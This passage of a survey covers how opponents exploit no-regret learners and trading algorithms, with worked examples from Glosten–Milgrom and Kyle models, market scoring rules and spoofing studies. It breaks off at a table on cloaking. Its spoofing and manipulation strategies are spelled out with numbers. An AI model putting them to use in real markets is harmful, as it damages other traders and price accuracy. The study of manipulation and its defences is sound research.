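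- An opponent who alternates still profits from the learner's movements, as in matching pennies. The gain grows at least in proportion to the sum of the rates over all rounds, as long as the learner continues to respond to small changes in its totals.

If the rate falls as 1/√t, both of the growing gains are of order √T, the same as without noise.

Noise can still reduce the gain. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, suppose noise either adds 20 to the gap between the learner's two totals or subtracts 20 from it, with equal probability. This is ten times the gap of 2 that the opponent creates by showing tails. The opponent's expected gain per pair of rounds falls from 0.0997 to (tanh(1.1) − tanh(0.9))/2, or 0.042, and its total over 10,000 rounds falls from 498 to about 210. The learner's choices now look almost random, but the opponent still profits because their average shifts after each move.

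Noise that builds up over time protects the learner better. If the learning rate falls slowly, the accumulated noise eventually outweighs the totals, and the learner barely reacts to the opponent. With a rate that falls as t^(−1/4), an opponent who alternates in matching pennies earns an amount of order T^(3/4) without noise, but only √T with accumulating noise. However, the learner also becomes less responsive to real patterns.

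### Selling to a buyer who learns

Outside zero-sum games, the opponent's gain need not equal the learner's loss, so a limit on the learner's regret does not limit the opponent's gain. A learner with low regret still does about as well as its best fixed action, but the opponent can make every fixed action do badly. Two traders who deal only with each other play a zero-sum game in money, before fees. Most traders, however, also have customers, hedges or positions elsewhere, so an opponent can lose to the learner in one place to gain more in another. Some automated market makers cap their total loss by design, but low regret alone does not cap a learning algorithm's total loss.

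*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's algorithm is "mean-based", meaning it rarely picks an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Multiplicative weights and common versions of EXP3 have this property. The assumption has some support, since the paper cites earlier work in which most bidders for advertising on Bing behaved in a way consistent with no-regret learning.

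The seller gives the item away at first and later charges more than it is worth. Suppose the item is worth $5 to the buyer. For 1,000 rounds, the seller gives it free to anyone who bids $10 and gives nothing for lower bids. After that, anyone who bids $10 pays $10. The buyer's cumulative profit from bidding $10 rises to $5,000 and then falls by $5 a round, so the buyer keeps bidding $10 for about another 1,000 rounds. By then it has received items worth $10,000 and paid $10,000. Its regret is about zero because never bidding would also have earned nothing.

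With one known value, the seller could have charged $5 from the start. The method matters when the value varies and only the buyer knows it. If the value is equally likely to be $1, $2 or $3, the best fixed price is $2, which the buyer accepts two-thirds of the time, for an average of $1.33 a round. The seller can get arbitrarily close to the item's full average value of $2 by coordinating the free and expensive periods across different bids. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several buyers. The seller there knows that the buyers are mean-based, but not which algorithm they use.

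A mean-based buyer can keep part of the value by refusing to bid more than the item is worth to it. The seller's method depends on such bids, which are never profitable in ordinary first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Even against this buyer, the seller can earn more than the best fixed price would bring by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it over time. Braverman and colleagues also construct a no-regret algorithm that removes the seller's advantage entirely, so the seller does best by charging the best fixed price in every round. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (2018) considers a more sophisticated buyer who minimises policy regret and so accounts for how the seller reacts to its bids.

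### The Stackelberg benchmark and swap regret

To decide whether an opponent is exploiting a learner, one needs to know what the opponent could have earned honestly. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use the Stackelberg value, which is what a player earns by publicly committing to a strategy first and letting the other side choose its best reply. They prove that, under mild conditions, an opponent can always earn about this much per round from a no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner, it can sometimes earn more. This game is a slightly simplified version of their example, with the opponent's payoff first in each cell and the learner's second:

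| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is zero. If the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the opponent loses 2 a round. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than zero.

Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest running total. During the first half the learner plays Left, and the totals reach 50 for Left, −5,000 for Middle and 0 for Right. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total stays below Right's until the very end, so the learner plays Right. The opponent therefore collects 2 in each of about 4,950 rounds,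 or 9,900 in all. The learner ends with zero, which is as much as any fixed action would have earned, so it has no regret.

The learner did make an obvious mistake, however. In every round in which it played Right, Middle would have paid 1 more. Swap regret picks this up by allowing a separate replacement for each action:

Swap regret = max over π of Σ [uₜ(π(xₜ)) − uₜ(xₜ)]

Here π is a rule such as "wherever you played Right, play Middle instead", and uₜ(x) is the payoff of x against the opponent's actual move in round t. The learner's swap regret in the example is about 4,950. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, the opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. A known construction turns any ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with this property. The same cap holds for every no-regret learner when the game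 is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions.

An agent can have low swap regret and still have high policy regret, because swap regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. The market maker that always quotes a narrow spread also has zero swap regret, but it earns only a third of what it could.

In some games, an opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value even against a learner with no special protection. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies two bidders, one of whom is a mean-based learner. The other bidder can't beat the Stackelberg value if the learner's value for the item is fixed and publicly known, but can do much better in some auctions if that value is private and changes at random. Traders are usually in the private-value case, since what a share is worth to them depends on their own holdings and information.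 Protecting a learner in such games requires a stronger version of swap regret that allows for private information.

Most of these theorems assume a single learner, but markets have many. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that an opponent facing two or more learners is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value. In one example, two learners settle on a combination of actions that gives the opponent nothing, although another combination would be equally good for them and give the opponent 1 per round. If the learners have low swap regret, the opponent can still guarantee itself a weaker version of the Stackelberg value. Additional learners may therefore make exploitation less reliable, but the result doesn't limit how much an opponent can earn.

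### When both sides gain from manipulation

A learner can sometimes earn more without keeping its swap regret low. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites earlier work on contracts in which both the learner and the opponent earn more when the learner uses an algorithm that the opponent can manipulate.

The comparison of algorithms assumes a learner who knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every kind of opponent and clearly better against some. In some games, other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights. No algorithm dominates one with low swap regret, but many other algorithms are also undominated, so this criterion doesn't identify a best choice.

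An algorithm's menu is the set of average outcomes that an opponent can steer it to. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm offers that menu plus some further outcomes. The opponent picks the outcome it likes best, so the extra outcomes can help the learner if the opponent's favourite also suits the learner, and hurt it if their interests conflict. A market maker may gain from offering them to a customer with shares to sell, but they are a liability against a spoofer. Since the market maker often can't tell which it is facing, low swap regret is the more cautious choice.

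### What the opponent has to know

The exploits differ greatly in how much the opponent must know. Alternating in matching pennies works at any learning rate. Playing Top and then Bottom works against every mean-based learner, and so does the seller's generous start. To exploit where a noisy learner settles, the opponent needs the learner's schedule of learning rates and a good estimate of its average response. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much an opponent can earn if it knows the type of algorithm but not the payoffs.

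Even an opponent with full knowledge may be unable to find the best exploit. Assos and colleagues study a learner who always plays the action with the highest total past payoff, in games that need not be zero-sum. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can get the opponent arbitrarily close to its maximum earnings in all such games. This gives the learner only limited protection, since an opponent can profit from a strategy that earns much less than the maximum.

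No theorem can show whether a real opponent knows the learner's rule or could work it out. Many exchanges don't reveal who placed an order, so an opponent sees the combined reactions of many programs, some of which will have changed before it acts on what it saw. But it can experiment by placing small orders and watching what happens. Coscia's decoy orders relied only on other algorithms reacting to the order book in a predictable direction, which is closer to what the alternating player uses than to full knowledge of a rule. The theorems also don't show how many experiments an opponent would need or what they would cost, although simulations can test whether a learning program discovers an exploit by trial and error.

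## Models of prices set against strategic traders

Online learning theory allows any sequence of payoffs. Economists who model markets instead assume that traders want to make money, and work out what prices a market maker should set when some traders know more than it does. The adversary in these models can act only by placing orders, which it has to pay for, so the models are much closer to real trading than perturbation tests are. But the prices are usually right only if the market maker already knows things that a real one would have to learn.

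### The spread as protection

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows that a market maker needs a spread even if it has no costs and makes no profit. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $39 or $41. One trader in five knows which. The others buy or sell at random, perhaps because they need cash or have some to invest.

The market maker would lose money by selling at $40, because out of every 100 buyers, 20 know that the share is worth $41, and for the other 80 it is worth $40 on average. The break-even ask is therefore 0.2 × $41 + 0.8 × $40 = $40.20. The market maker then loses 80 cents to each of the 20 informed buyers and gains 20 cents from each of the other 80, so its losses and gains are both $16. By the same reasoning, the bid is $39.80. The uninformed traders pay for the spread, which lets the market maker break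 even on average without identifying the informed traders.

The market maker also learns from each trade. After one purchase, the probability that the share is worth $41 rises from 50% to 60%, and the quotes move up to $40.00 and $40.38. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the market maker's and the insiders' estimates of the value tend to converge over time. They also prove that the average spread squared, times the volume of trade, has an expected value below a bound that doesn't depend on what the insiders do.

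If there are too many insiders, or they know too much, the market maker may be unable to break even at any price, and the market shuts down. The shutdown can last, because insiders reveal their information by trading, and they can't trade while the market is shut. In the example a shutdown is impossible, since the uninformed traders accept any price. An increase in informed trading doesn't always hurt market makers. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), which trains market makers by reinforcement learning in a simulated order book, finds that informed orders do the most damage when there are few of them overall. With more of them, prices reflect the information sooner, and the market makers' profits tend to rise.

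Glosten and Milgrom assume that the market maker knows how informed and uninformed traders arrive. If two traders in five are informed, rather than one in five, the share is worth $40.40 on average when the first buyer arrives, so a market maker who still asks $40.20 loses an average of 20 cents on that sale.

### Kyle's model

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) lets the adversary, a single insider who knows the share's value v, choose how much to trade. The value is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σv. The insider orders x shares, and noise traders order a random amount u, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σu. The market maker sees only the total, x + u, and sets the price equal to the expected value of the share given that total.

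Kyle looks for an equilibrium in which the price is a straight-line function of the total order:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here λ is the price impact of one share. The insider expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is highest at

x = β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2λ)

The insider therefore stops halfway. Buying more would push the price up on all the shares in the order.

The market maker needs a λ that is right for an insider who trades this way. The best estimate of v from the total order is a regression, and its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the total:

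λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²)

Substituting β = 1/(2λ) gives

λ = σv/(2σu)

The insider's average profit is σv²/(4λ), or σvσu/2.

Suppose σv is $2 and σu is 100 shares. Then λ is 0.01, so an order for 100 shares moves the price by $1. If the share is worth $2 more than expected, the insider buys 100 shares, and the price rises by $1 on average. Across all values, the insider's average profit is $100 per auction. The noise traders lose λσu², which is also $100, and the market maker breaks even.

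Noise trading hides the insider's orders, and doubling it doubles the insider's profit. After one auction, the price reflects half of the insider's information, as measured by the variance of v. Kyle also models a series of auctions, in which the insider's trades reveal the information gradually. *Information in Securities Markets* (Back and Baruch, 2004) connects Kyle's model to the Glosten–Milgrom model by letting the informed trader in the latter choose when to trade.

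### When the market maker has to learn

The formula for λ needs σv and σu, and nobody announces either. For any λ that the market maker picks, its average profit against an insider who knows that λ is

λσu² − σv²/(4λ)

If the market maker believes that σu is 200 when it is really 100, it sets λ at 0.005. It then collects $50 from the noise traders and pays $200 to the insider, so it loses $150 per auction. An error in the other direction would earn it $150, but a competitor with better estimates could then offer lower price impact and take its business.

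An insider can profit by manipulating a market maker that estimates σu from past orders. In equilibrium, the insider and the noise traders contribute equally to the variance of the total order, so half of that variance is an estimate of σu². Suppose the market maker uses each month's estimate to set prices the next month. For one month, the insider trades 75 shares per dollar of mispricing instead of 50. This reduces the insider's average profit from $100 to $75 per auction but increases the variance of the orders, so the market maker raises its estimate of σu from 100 to about 127 and lowers λ to 0.0078. The next month, the insider goes back to maximising immediate profit and earns about $127 per auction. The estimate then drifts back to 100, but the insider's extra profit over all the later months is more than twice the profit it gave up in the first.

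Kyle assumes that the insider takes the pricing rule as given and can't influence it by committing to a strategy. That is reasonable when the market maker already knows the parameters, but if the market maker has to learn them, the insider has a reason to sacrifice profit now for better prices later. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews models in which an insider trades against their own information to manipulate how prices develop.

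Learning can also fail to reach equilibrium without any manipulation. In *Is Kyle's equilibrium model stable?*, Çetin and Larsen (2023) start close to the equilibrium and have the market makers and the insider take turns best-responding to each other's latest strategy. With one or two trading times, the strategies return to the equilibrium. With three or more, they generally do not, whatever the standard deviations of the asset's value (σv) and of noise trading (σu). In an example with three trading times, an error of one part in ten billion in the variance of noise trading led to a completely different solution. In that solution, second-round prices fall when traders buy, so no sensible market maker would use it.

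Each response overshoots, so the error changes sign and roughly doubles with each round of adjustment. If the insider in the example learned more cautiously, moving only halfway to each new best response, small errors would shrink instead. The result therefore applies to fast adjustment and doesn't show that every learner will fail.

Recent work on market makers that learn usually restricts the trader they face. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) studies several market makers who don't know how the asset's value is distributed. A trader who knows the value buys if it is above the mid price and sells otherwise. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium quotes are 0.25 and 0.75. Onger and Foscari prove that, under a further condition on the distribution, market makers with low internal regret (a relative of swap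 regret) approach the equilibrium prices on average as the tick shrinks. But the trader follows a fixed rule, picking the better side in each round and never giving up profit now to influence later quotes.

*Market Making without Regret* (2024) treats the market maker's problem as online learning. *Online Market Making and the Value of Observing the Order Book* (2026) reports that a market maker who sees only its own trades gets weak guarantees. This is one reason to watch the order book despite the risk of spoofing.

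*Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book* (2026) proves that regret grows only about as fast as √T even if the asset's market price follows an arbitrary path. The bound applies to ordinary regret rather than policy regret, and it requires the traders' own valuations to come from a fixed distribution. The paper treats adversarial valuations as a separate question.

Other models let both sides learn. In *Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets* (2024), a broker estimates an informed client's signal from prices or the client's orders, but in the numerical examples the broker knows the true parameters of the process behind the signal. In *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), a market maker and a trader both update their strategies every round, and the asset stays overpriced. Each one's expected gain is its shareholding times the expected price change, so when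 both hold shares, both gain from a rising price. Later simulations put Q-learning programs in Kyle's market.

### Price rules that trades alone can drain

A pricing rule has a worse flaw than letting insiders profit from their information if a trader who knows nothing about the asset can profit just by buying and then selling the same amount. Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, call such a round trip "price manipulation" if its expected profit is positive.

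Suppose each trade permanently moves the price by the square root of its size, and fills at the price it leaves behind. A trader makes nine purchases of one unit each and then sells all nine units at once. Prices are relative to the starting price:

| | Square-root impact | Linear impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nine purchases of one unit | Filled at 1, 2, …, 9 | Filled at 1, 2, …, 9 |
| Total cost | 45 | 45 |
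| Price change from selling nine units | −3 | −9 |
| Sale price | 6 | 0 |
| Proceeds | 54 | 0 |
| Profit | 9 | −45 |

Under the square-root rule, small trades move the price too much relative to large ones. The trader therefore pushes the price up with small purchases, then sells everything in one large trade. Two Norwegian day traders exploited a similar flaw in a broker's program, whose quotes moved as much for small trades as for large ones.

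A fixed fee per unit traded can't repair the rule. A fee of 0.50 would cancel the profit of 9, since the trader buys nine units and sells nine. But if the trader made 100 purchases instead, the profit before fees would be 3,950, or almost 20 per unit traded.

Huberman and Stanzl prove that if price impact is permanent and doesn't change over time, only linear impact rules out expected profits from buying shares and selling them again. Temporary impact, which affects only one trade, doesn't have to be linear. Kyle's rule meets this condition. With λ = 0.01, an uninformed trader who buys 100 shares and then sells them expects to lose $100.

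Researchers often find that large trades have less impact per share than small ones in real markets. In *No-Dynamic-Arbitrage and Market Impact*, Jim Gatheral (2010) explains that this can happen without creating easy profits because the impact fades. If the price had slipped from 9 to 8 before the large sale in the example, the units would have sold at 5 and the profit would have been zero. Gatheral shows that if impact grows with the rate of trading v as v^δ and fades with time t as t^(−γ), then δ + γ must be at least 1 to rule out such profits, so square-root impact requires γ to be at least one half. He also shows that if impact fades exponentially, it must be linear in the rate of trading.

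A market maker that learns can break the condition that impact stays constant over time. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a trader buys 100 shares one at a time. The price rises by $1, and the trader pays $50.50 more than the shares would have cost at the starting price. If the market maker takes these purchases for noise and lowers λ to 0.004, the trader can sell all 100 shares at once for 60 cents above the starting price and make $9.50. The change in λ made the round trip profitable, even though impact was linear before and after it.

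### A market maker with a limited loss

There is a pricing rule with a guarantee against every adaptive trader. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed the logarithmic market scoring rule for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a certain outcome happens. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that the market maker has sold, and define the cost function

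C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A trader whose order changes the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b)/(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)). The larger the constant b, the more contracts it takes to move the price. Multiplicative weights, a no-regret algorithm, uses the same formula for its probabilities, with learning rate η = 1/b.

The rule is path-independent, meaning the total payment depends only on the starting and ending totals. If nobody else trades in between, splitting an order into smaller pieces does not change its cost, and a round trip costs zero. If others do trade, a round trip can make or lose money for the trader, but all traders' payments still add up to C(q) − C(0).

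The limit on the loss follows from this. If outcome i happens, the market maker owes qᵢ, so its loss is

qᵢ − C(q) + C(0)

C(q) is never less than qᵢ, because the sum inside the logarithm includes e^(qᵢ/b). The loss is therefore at most C(0), which is b ln n. With b = 100 and two outcomes, the market maker can lose at most about $69.31. This bound holds even if the traders know the rule, see every trade, learn, conspire and know the outcome in advance, because the proof uses only the final totals. The market maker doesn't need to know anything about the traders.

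The quotes in the Glosten–Milgrom example follow the same curve as those of a market scoring rule with b of about 2.5, since each net purchase multiplies the odds that the share is worth $41 by 1.5. Even if every trader is informed and keeps buying, the market maker loses at most about $2.94 by misjudging the number of informed traders, provided that the share ends up at $39 or $41. The loss has no such limit if the share could have any value.

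The $69.30 limit is per market, so someone who opens a new market with the same b on each of 250 trading days could lose about $17,300 in a year.

A limit on the market maker's loss doesn't keep its prices accurate. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens is priced at 50 cents. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule with liquidity parameter b = 100, a trader can buy 100 contracts for $62.01 and raise the price to 73 cents. The contracts are worth $50 on average, so the trader's expected loss is $12.01. Other traders can profit by selling at 73 cents, which should bring the price back down, but only if they know the price is too high and have the money to trade.

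The manipulator may still profit overall by making more than $12 elsewhere, perhaps from a contract whose payment depends on the market price, or from a program that reads this price and trades on another exchange. A higher b makes the distortion more expensive but also raises the limit on the market maker's loss. With b = 1,000, the same price change costs the manipulator about $120 on average, and the market maker could lose up to $693.

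### Why rational traders don't eliminate spoofing

Traders on an exchange can spoof by placing orders to move the price and cancelling them before they execute. Spoofing is impossible in a market scoring rule, because every order trades at once. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) proves that spoofing can persist even though the market maker expects it.

They add cancelled orders to a Glosten–Milgrom market. A trader who wants to buy can first place a sell order, cancel it and then buy. The market maker sees only a cancelled sell order followed by a purchase. This could be one spoofer or two honest traders. In the earlier example, where the share is worth $39 or $41 and one trader in five is informed, a spoofer who buys carries the same information as any other buyer, so the share would be worth $40.20 on average. With two honest traders, one selling and one buying, the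 information cancels out and the share would be worth $40. The market maker can't tell which it is facing, so the break-even ask is

$40 + $0.20 × the probability that the trader is a spoofer

As long as some honest traders cancel orders, the spoofer pays less than the $40.20 it would pay by buying directly, even though the market maker has worked out the probabilities correctly.

If honest traders cancel half of their orders and 10% of all traders spoof, the formula in Williams and Skrzypacz implies that 32% of these sequences come from spoofers and that the ask is $40.06. If 30% of traders spoof, that share rises to 64% and the ask to $40.13, so the discount shrinks from 14 cents to 7. Spoofing therefore limits itself but doesn't disappear. The market maker would recognise every spoofer, and the discount would be zero, only if honest traders never cancelled.

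An expected penalty reduces spoofing further. If 30% of traders could spoof and each faces an expected penalty of 10 cents a share, about 17% of all traders spoof, since at that point the discount has fallen to 10 cents. The discount also depends on how many traders are informed, and spoofing is most common when that number is neither very low nor very high. When few traders are informed, orders barely move the price, so spoofing achieves little. When many are, a sell order followed by a buy order looks suspicious, because informed traders would all be on the same side.

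The market maker still breaks even in this equilibrium, so a guarantee about its own profit would hold. The harm is that prices become less informative about the asset's value and more volatile, and spreads widen. In one numerical example, where the asset is worth either 1 or −1, the gap between the average buying and selling prices grows from 1.08 to 1.19. Williams and Skrzypacz also find that traders can profit by spoofing one asset and trading another whose value is correlated with it, so a market maker who watches only one market would miss half of the pattern.

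### What a spoofer risks and gains

In that model, spoofers cancel before their orders can fill. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) includes the risk of a fill. In its simplest example, a trader needs two shares, and one share is on offer at 10, one at 11 and so on. Buying immediately costs 21. If the trader waits, the whole order book moves up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise, so the expected cost is 19 + 4p. At p = 0.5 the expected cost is also 21, so waiting doesn't help.

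The trader could instead place a spoof sell order of one share while waiting, which lowers p. If the order fills, which happens with probability q, the trader has to buy back an extra share at a loss of 1, so the expected cost becomes 19 + 4p + q. If the spoof order reduces p from 0.5 to 0.4, it saves 0.4 and is worthwhile if q is below 0.4. In the full model, spoofing is also more attractive when the trader has a large order to complete, or when the book is close to balanced and one more order can tip it.

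*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, calculates the best strategy for an investor who has 300 seconds to sell 30 shares. At each moment, the investor can wait with an ordinary sell order at the ask, add spoof bids or sell immediately at the bid. The model uses Nasdaq data for Intel from October 2017, when market orders to buy arrived about five times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a balanced one. The investor pays an expected fine for every second of spoofing.

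These are the averages over 10,000 simulations for three levels of the fine:

| Expected fine per second | Shares sold through waiting orders | Shares sold immediately | Shares bought through spoof orders | Extra revenue before the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $0 |
| 2.7 cents | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $7.07 |
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $12.13 |

The investor never spoofs when the fine is 4 cents a second. With no fine, spoofing earns an extra 40 cents per share, which is 40 times the market's one-cent spread. Even the spoof orders that fill add to the profit, because the false demand pushes up the price and the investor can resell those shares for more. In another simulation with no fine, the share price after five minutes was about 52 cents higher than it was without spoofing.

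These gains are probably much too high for a real market, since the other traders in the model keep believing the order book for the full five minutes. But the model shows why a fill isn't always a loss for the spoofer. A defence that relies on the risk of fills works only if someone sells into the false demand and the price then falls.

A trading program may discover manipulative strategies even if its designer never intended it to. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, models a market maker that chooses orders based on its inventory and on which side of the book is heavier. No single action is manipulative, but some sequences amount to spoofing or similar manipulation. The thesis derives conditions under which the most profitable strategy includes such sequences, and finds that Nasdaq data meet them. The more inventory risk the market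 maker tolerates, the more often it manipulates. The result applies to any learning algorithm that finds the most profitable strategy of this kind, but it doesn't show how long an algorithm would need to find it.

### What the spoofing models assume away

Cartea and colleagues give the spoofer a full strategy but assume that the other traders never become suspicious. Tao and colleagues assume a single spoofer and a market that returns to normal as soon as the spoof order is gone. In both models, the victims cannot learn from their losses and change how they read the order book.

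Williams and Skrzypacz model a suspicious market maker but simplify the trading. Their model has only two rounds, and traders use cancellable market orders instead of limit orders that wait in a book. Models in which informed traders place limit orders usually have no exact solution, so researchers solve them numerically.

The model's market maker also knows what fraction of traders spoof and how often honest traders cancel. If it believed that 10% of traders spoof when 30% do, it would ask $40.06 for a share worth $40.13 on average, and lose about 6 cents on each sale. A real market maker would have to estimate these numbers from cancelled orders, some of which come from spoofers.

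## Simulated markets with a spoofer and traders who learn

To simulate a market, researchers write a program for each kind of trader, let the programs trade through an order book, and measure who gains and who loses. Some of the simulated traders can make estimates from past orders, including fake ones. Researchers give up exact formulas by using simulations, but they can let the spoofer's victims change how they trade. The main study of this kind, by Wang and colleagues, includes traders who ignore the order book and traders who learn from it.

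### The traders and the spoofer

The market has 28 or 65 ordinary traders and one asset, whose true value fluctuates around 100,000. Trading lasts 10,000 time steps. About once every 200 steps, each trader receives an estimate of the value and a random instruction to buy or sell. It then cancels its old order and places a new one for a single unit. Traders also have private reasons to hold the asset, so a trade can benefit both sides. A trader's surplus is its final cash plus what its holdings are worth to it.

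Traders who ignore the order book use a strategy called zero intelligence. Suppose such a trader expects the asset's final value to be 100,000 and would get a private benefit of 400 from one more unit. It subtracts a random profit margin, say 300, from the total of 100,400 and bids 100,100.

The learners use a method called heuristic belief learning. They look at the orders placed around the last few trades and estimate the chance that a bid at price P would fill:

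chance = (F + S) / (F + S + U)

F is the number of bids at P or below that filled, S is the number of sell orders at P or below, and U is the number of bids at P or above that went unfilled. The idea is that a bid at P should succeed if lower bids did, and fail if higher bids did. The learner then picks the price that maximizes its profit times the estimated chance that the bid fills.

The spoofer keeps a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid. The book normally holds only about 12 units a side with 28 traders, and 30 with 65. To see how this misleads a learner, suppose it values a unit at 110 and considers only two bids, 100 and 103. The best bid is 102, so the spoofer bids at 101:

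| Learner's bid | F + S | U | Chance of a fill | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no spoofing | 3 | 2 | 60% | 6.00 |
| 103, no spoofing | 4 | 1 | 80% | 5.60 |
| 100, with spoofing | 3 | 202 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 103, with spoofing | 4 | 1 | 80% | 5.60 |

The 200 unfilled units make a bid of 100 look hopeless, but they don't count against a bid of 103. The learner therefore bids 3 more than it otherwise would. (An order counts fully as unfilled only after 200 steps, so the effect takes some time to build up.)

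These learners' memory covers only two to eight trades, so a cancelled spoof order soon drops out of their calculations. But the formula treats every unfilled bid as genuine, even after repeated spoofing, so the learners can respond only by switching to another strategy.

The spoofer in this model takes no risk with its fake orders. The other traders buy or sell one unit at a time, so a sale fills the best bid and never reaches the spoof order, and the spoofer moves its order before the next trader arrives.

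### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

Wang and colleagues use empirical game-theoretic analysis to find out which strategies traders would choose. They start with a list of eleven strategies: seven versions of zero intelligence with different profit margins and four versions of belief learning with different memory lengths. They assign strategies to the traders, run the market thousands of times and record each strategy's average surplus. They then look for a mix in which no trader would earn more by switching to another strategy on the list. If a strategy outside the mix does better, they add it and search again.

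There are about 470 million ways to divide eleven strategies among 28 interchangeable traders, far too many to simulate. The researchers therefore approximate the game with a four-player version, which has only 1,001 combinations. They still simulate all 28 traders. To find one player's payoff, they assign that player's strategy to one trader and split the other 27 evenly among the other three players' strategies.

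Without a spoofer, learners appear in equilibrium in 16 of the 18 markets tested. Learning is most common when the asset's value is fairly stable and traders' own estimates of it are poor, because other traders' orders are then most useful. Learning usually benefits the whole market. In one stable market with 28 traders, total surplus was about 16,900 when nobody could learn from the order book and about 18,200 when they could, out of a maximum of about 18,400.

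### The cost of spoofing

Wang and colleagues first added the spoofer while everyone else kept the same strategy. They ran each simulation twice, with identical arrivals and values, so any difference came from the spoof orders. In separate runs, they measured the profit of a trader who buys one unit cheaply, waits 1,000 steps and sells it, with or without spoofing in between. These are the averages:

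| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the learners' total surplus | −184 | −238 |
| Change in the non-learners' total surplus | +19 | +40 |
| Attacker's profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Attacker's profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |

Non-learners gain because they can sell to learners who bid too much. As a group, ordinary traders lose 165 in the smaller market and 198 in the larger one, while spoofing adds about 4 to the attacker's profit, so the harm is about 40 times the gain. Most of the loss arises because distorted prices prevent some useful trades and cause some bad ones, not because money is transferred to someone else.

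That ratio is probably too high for a spoofer who operates on a larger scale. The losses come from runs with 9,000 steps of spoofing. The attacker who earned the extra 4 spoofed for only 1,000 steps and had a single unit to sell. In a later experiment by the same researchers, the attacker could buy many units before spoofing. In one market, the other traders' surplus fell by about 430 and the attacker's profit rose by about 130, so the harm was three or four times the gain.

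The one-unit attack should be easy to deter because it gains so little. Spoofing added at most 11.5 to the attacker's average profit in these markets, so an expected penalty of 12 per run would have made it unprofitable. But the same penalty would not deter an attacker with many units to sell, or one who profits from the distorted price in another market.

The price distortion from spoofing tends to grow when learners outnumber non-learners, because learners take each other's higher bids as confirmation. Non-learners pull prices back towards the true value.

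### When traders can change strategy

Wang and colleagues then repeated the equilibrium search with the spoofer present. In most markets fewer traders learned from the book, but learners still appeared in equilibrium in 14 of the 18 markets. These are some of the results for 65 traders, with ranges where the researchers found several equilibria:

| Changes in value | Traders' own estimates | Learners without spoofing | Learners with spoofing | Surplus without spoofing | Surplus with spoofing |
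|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Poor | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Large | Good | 37% | 0–29% | 42,455 | 39,502–41,815 |
| Large | Medium | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |

Some traders keep learning from the order book because it still contains genuine orders, and the information in those orders is usually worth more than the losses from spoofing. As long as they do, a spoofer can still move prices. Market forces therefore reduce the problem without removing it, much as Williams and Skrzypacz found in their model of cancelled orders.

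The largest losses occur where spoofing leads all traders to stop learning from the order book. In the last market in the table, total surplus falls by at least 2,000, about ten times the average direct harm in the earlier test. Ignoring the book protects each trader from the spoofer, but when everyone ignores it, prices contain less information and the market works much less well.

### Hiding the best prices

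One proposed remedy is a fee for cancelling orders, but critics object that it would also discourage market makers, who need to cancel often. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, propose that the exchange hide the best few price levels on each side of the book. A spoofer who doesn't want its fake bid to fill has to place it below the first visible bid, where it has less influence. However, hiding these levels also deprives learners of the most useful part of the book.

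The 2021 study tests this with 64 traders and an attacker who can choose whether to spoof. The table gives the ordinary traders' total surplus in equilibrium, with the probability of spoofing in brackets. The surplus figures are midpoints of 95% confidence intervals, which extend about 100 to 180 in each direction:

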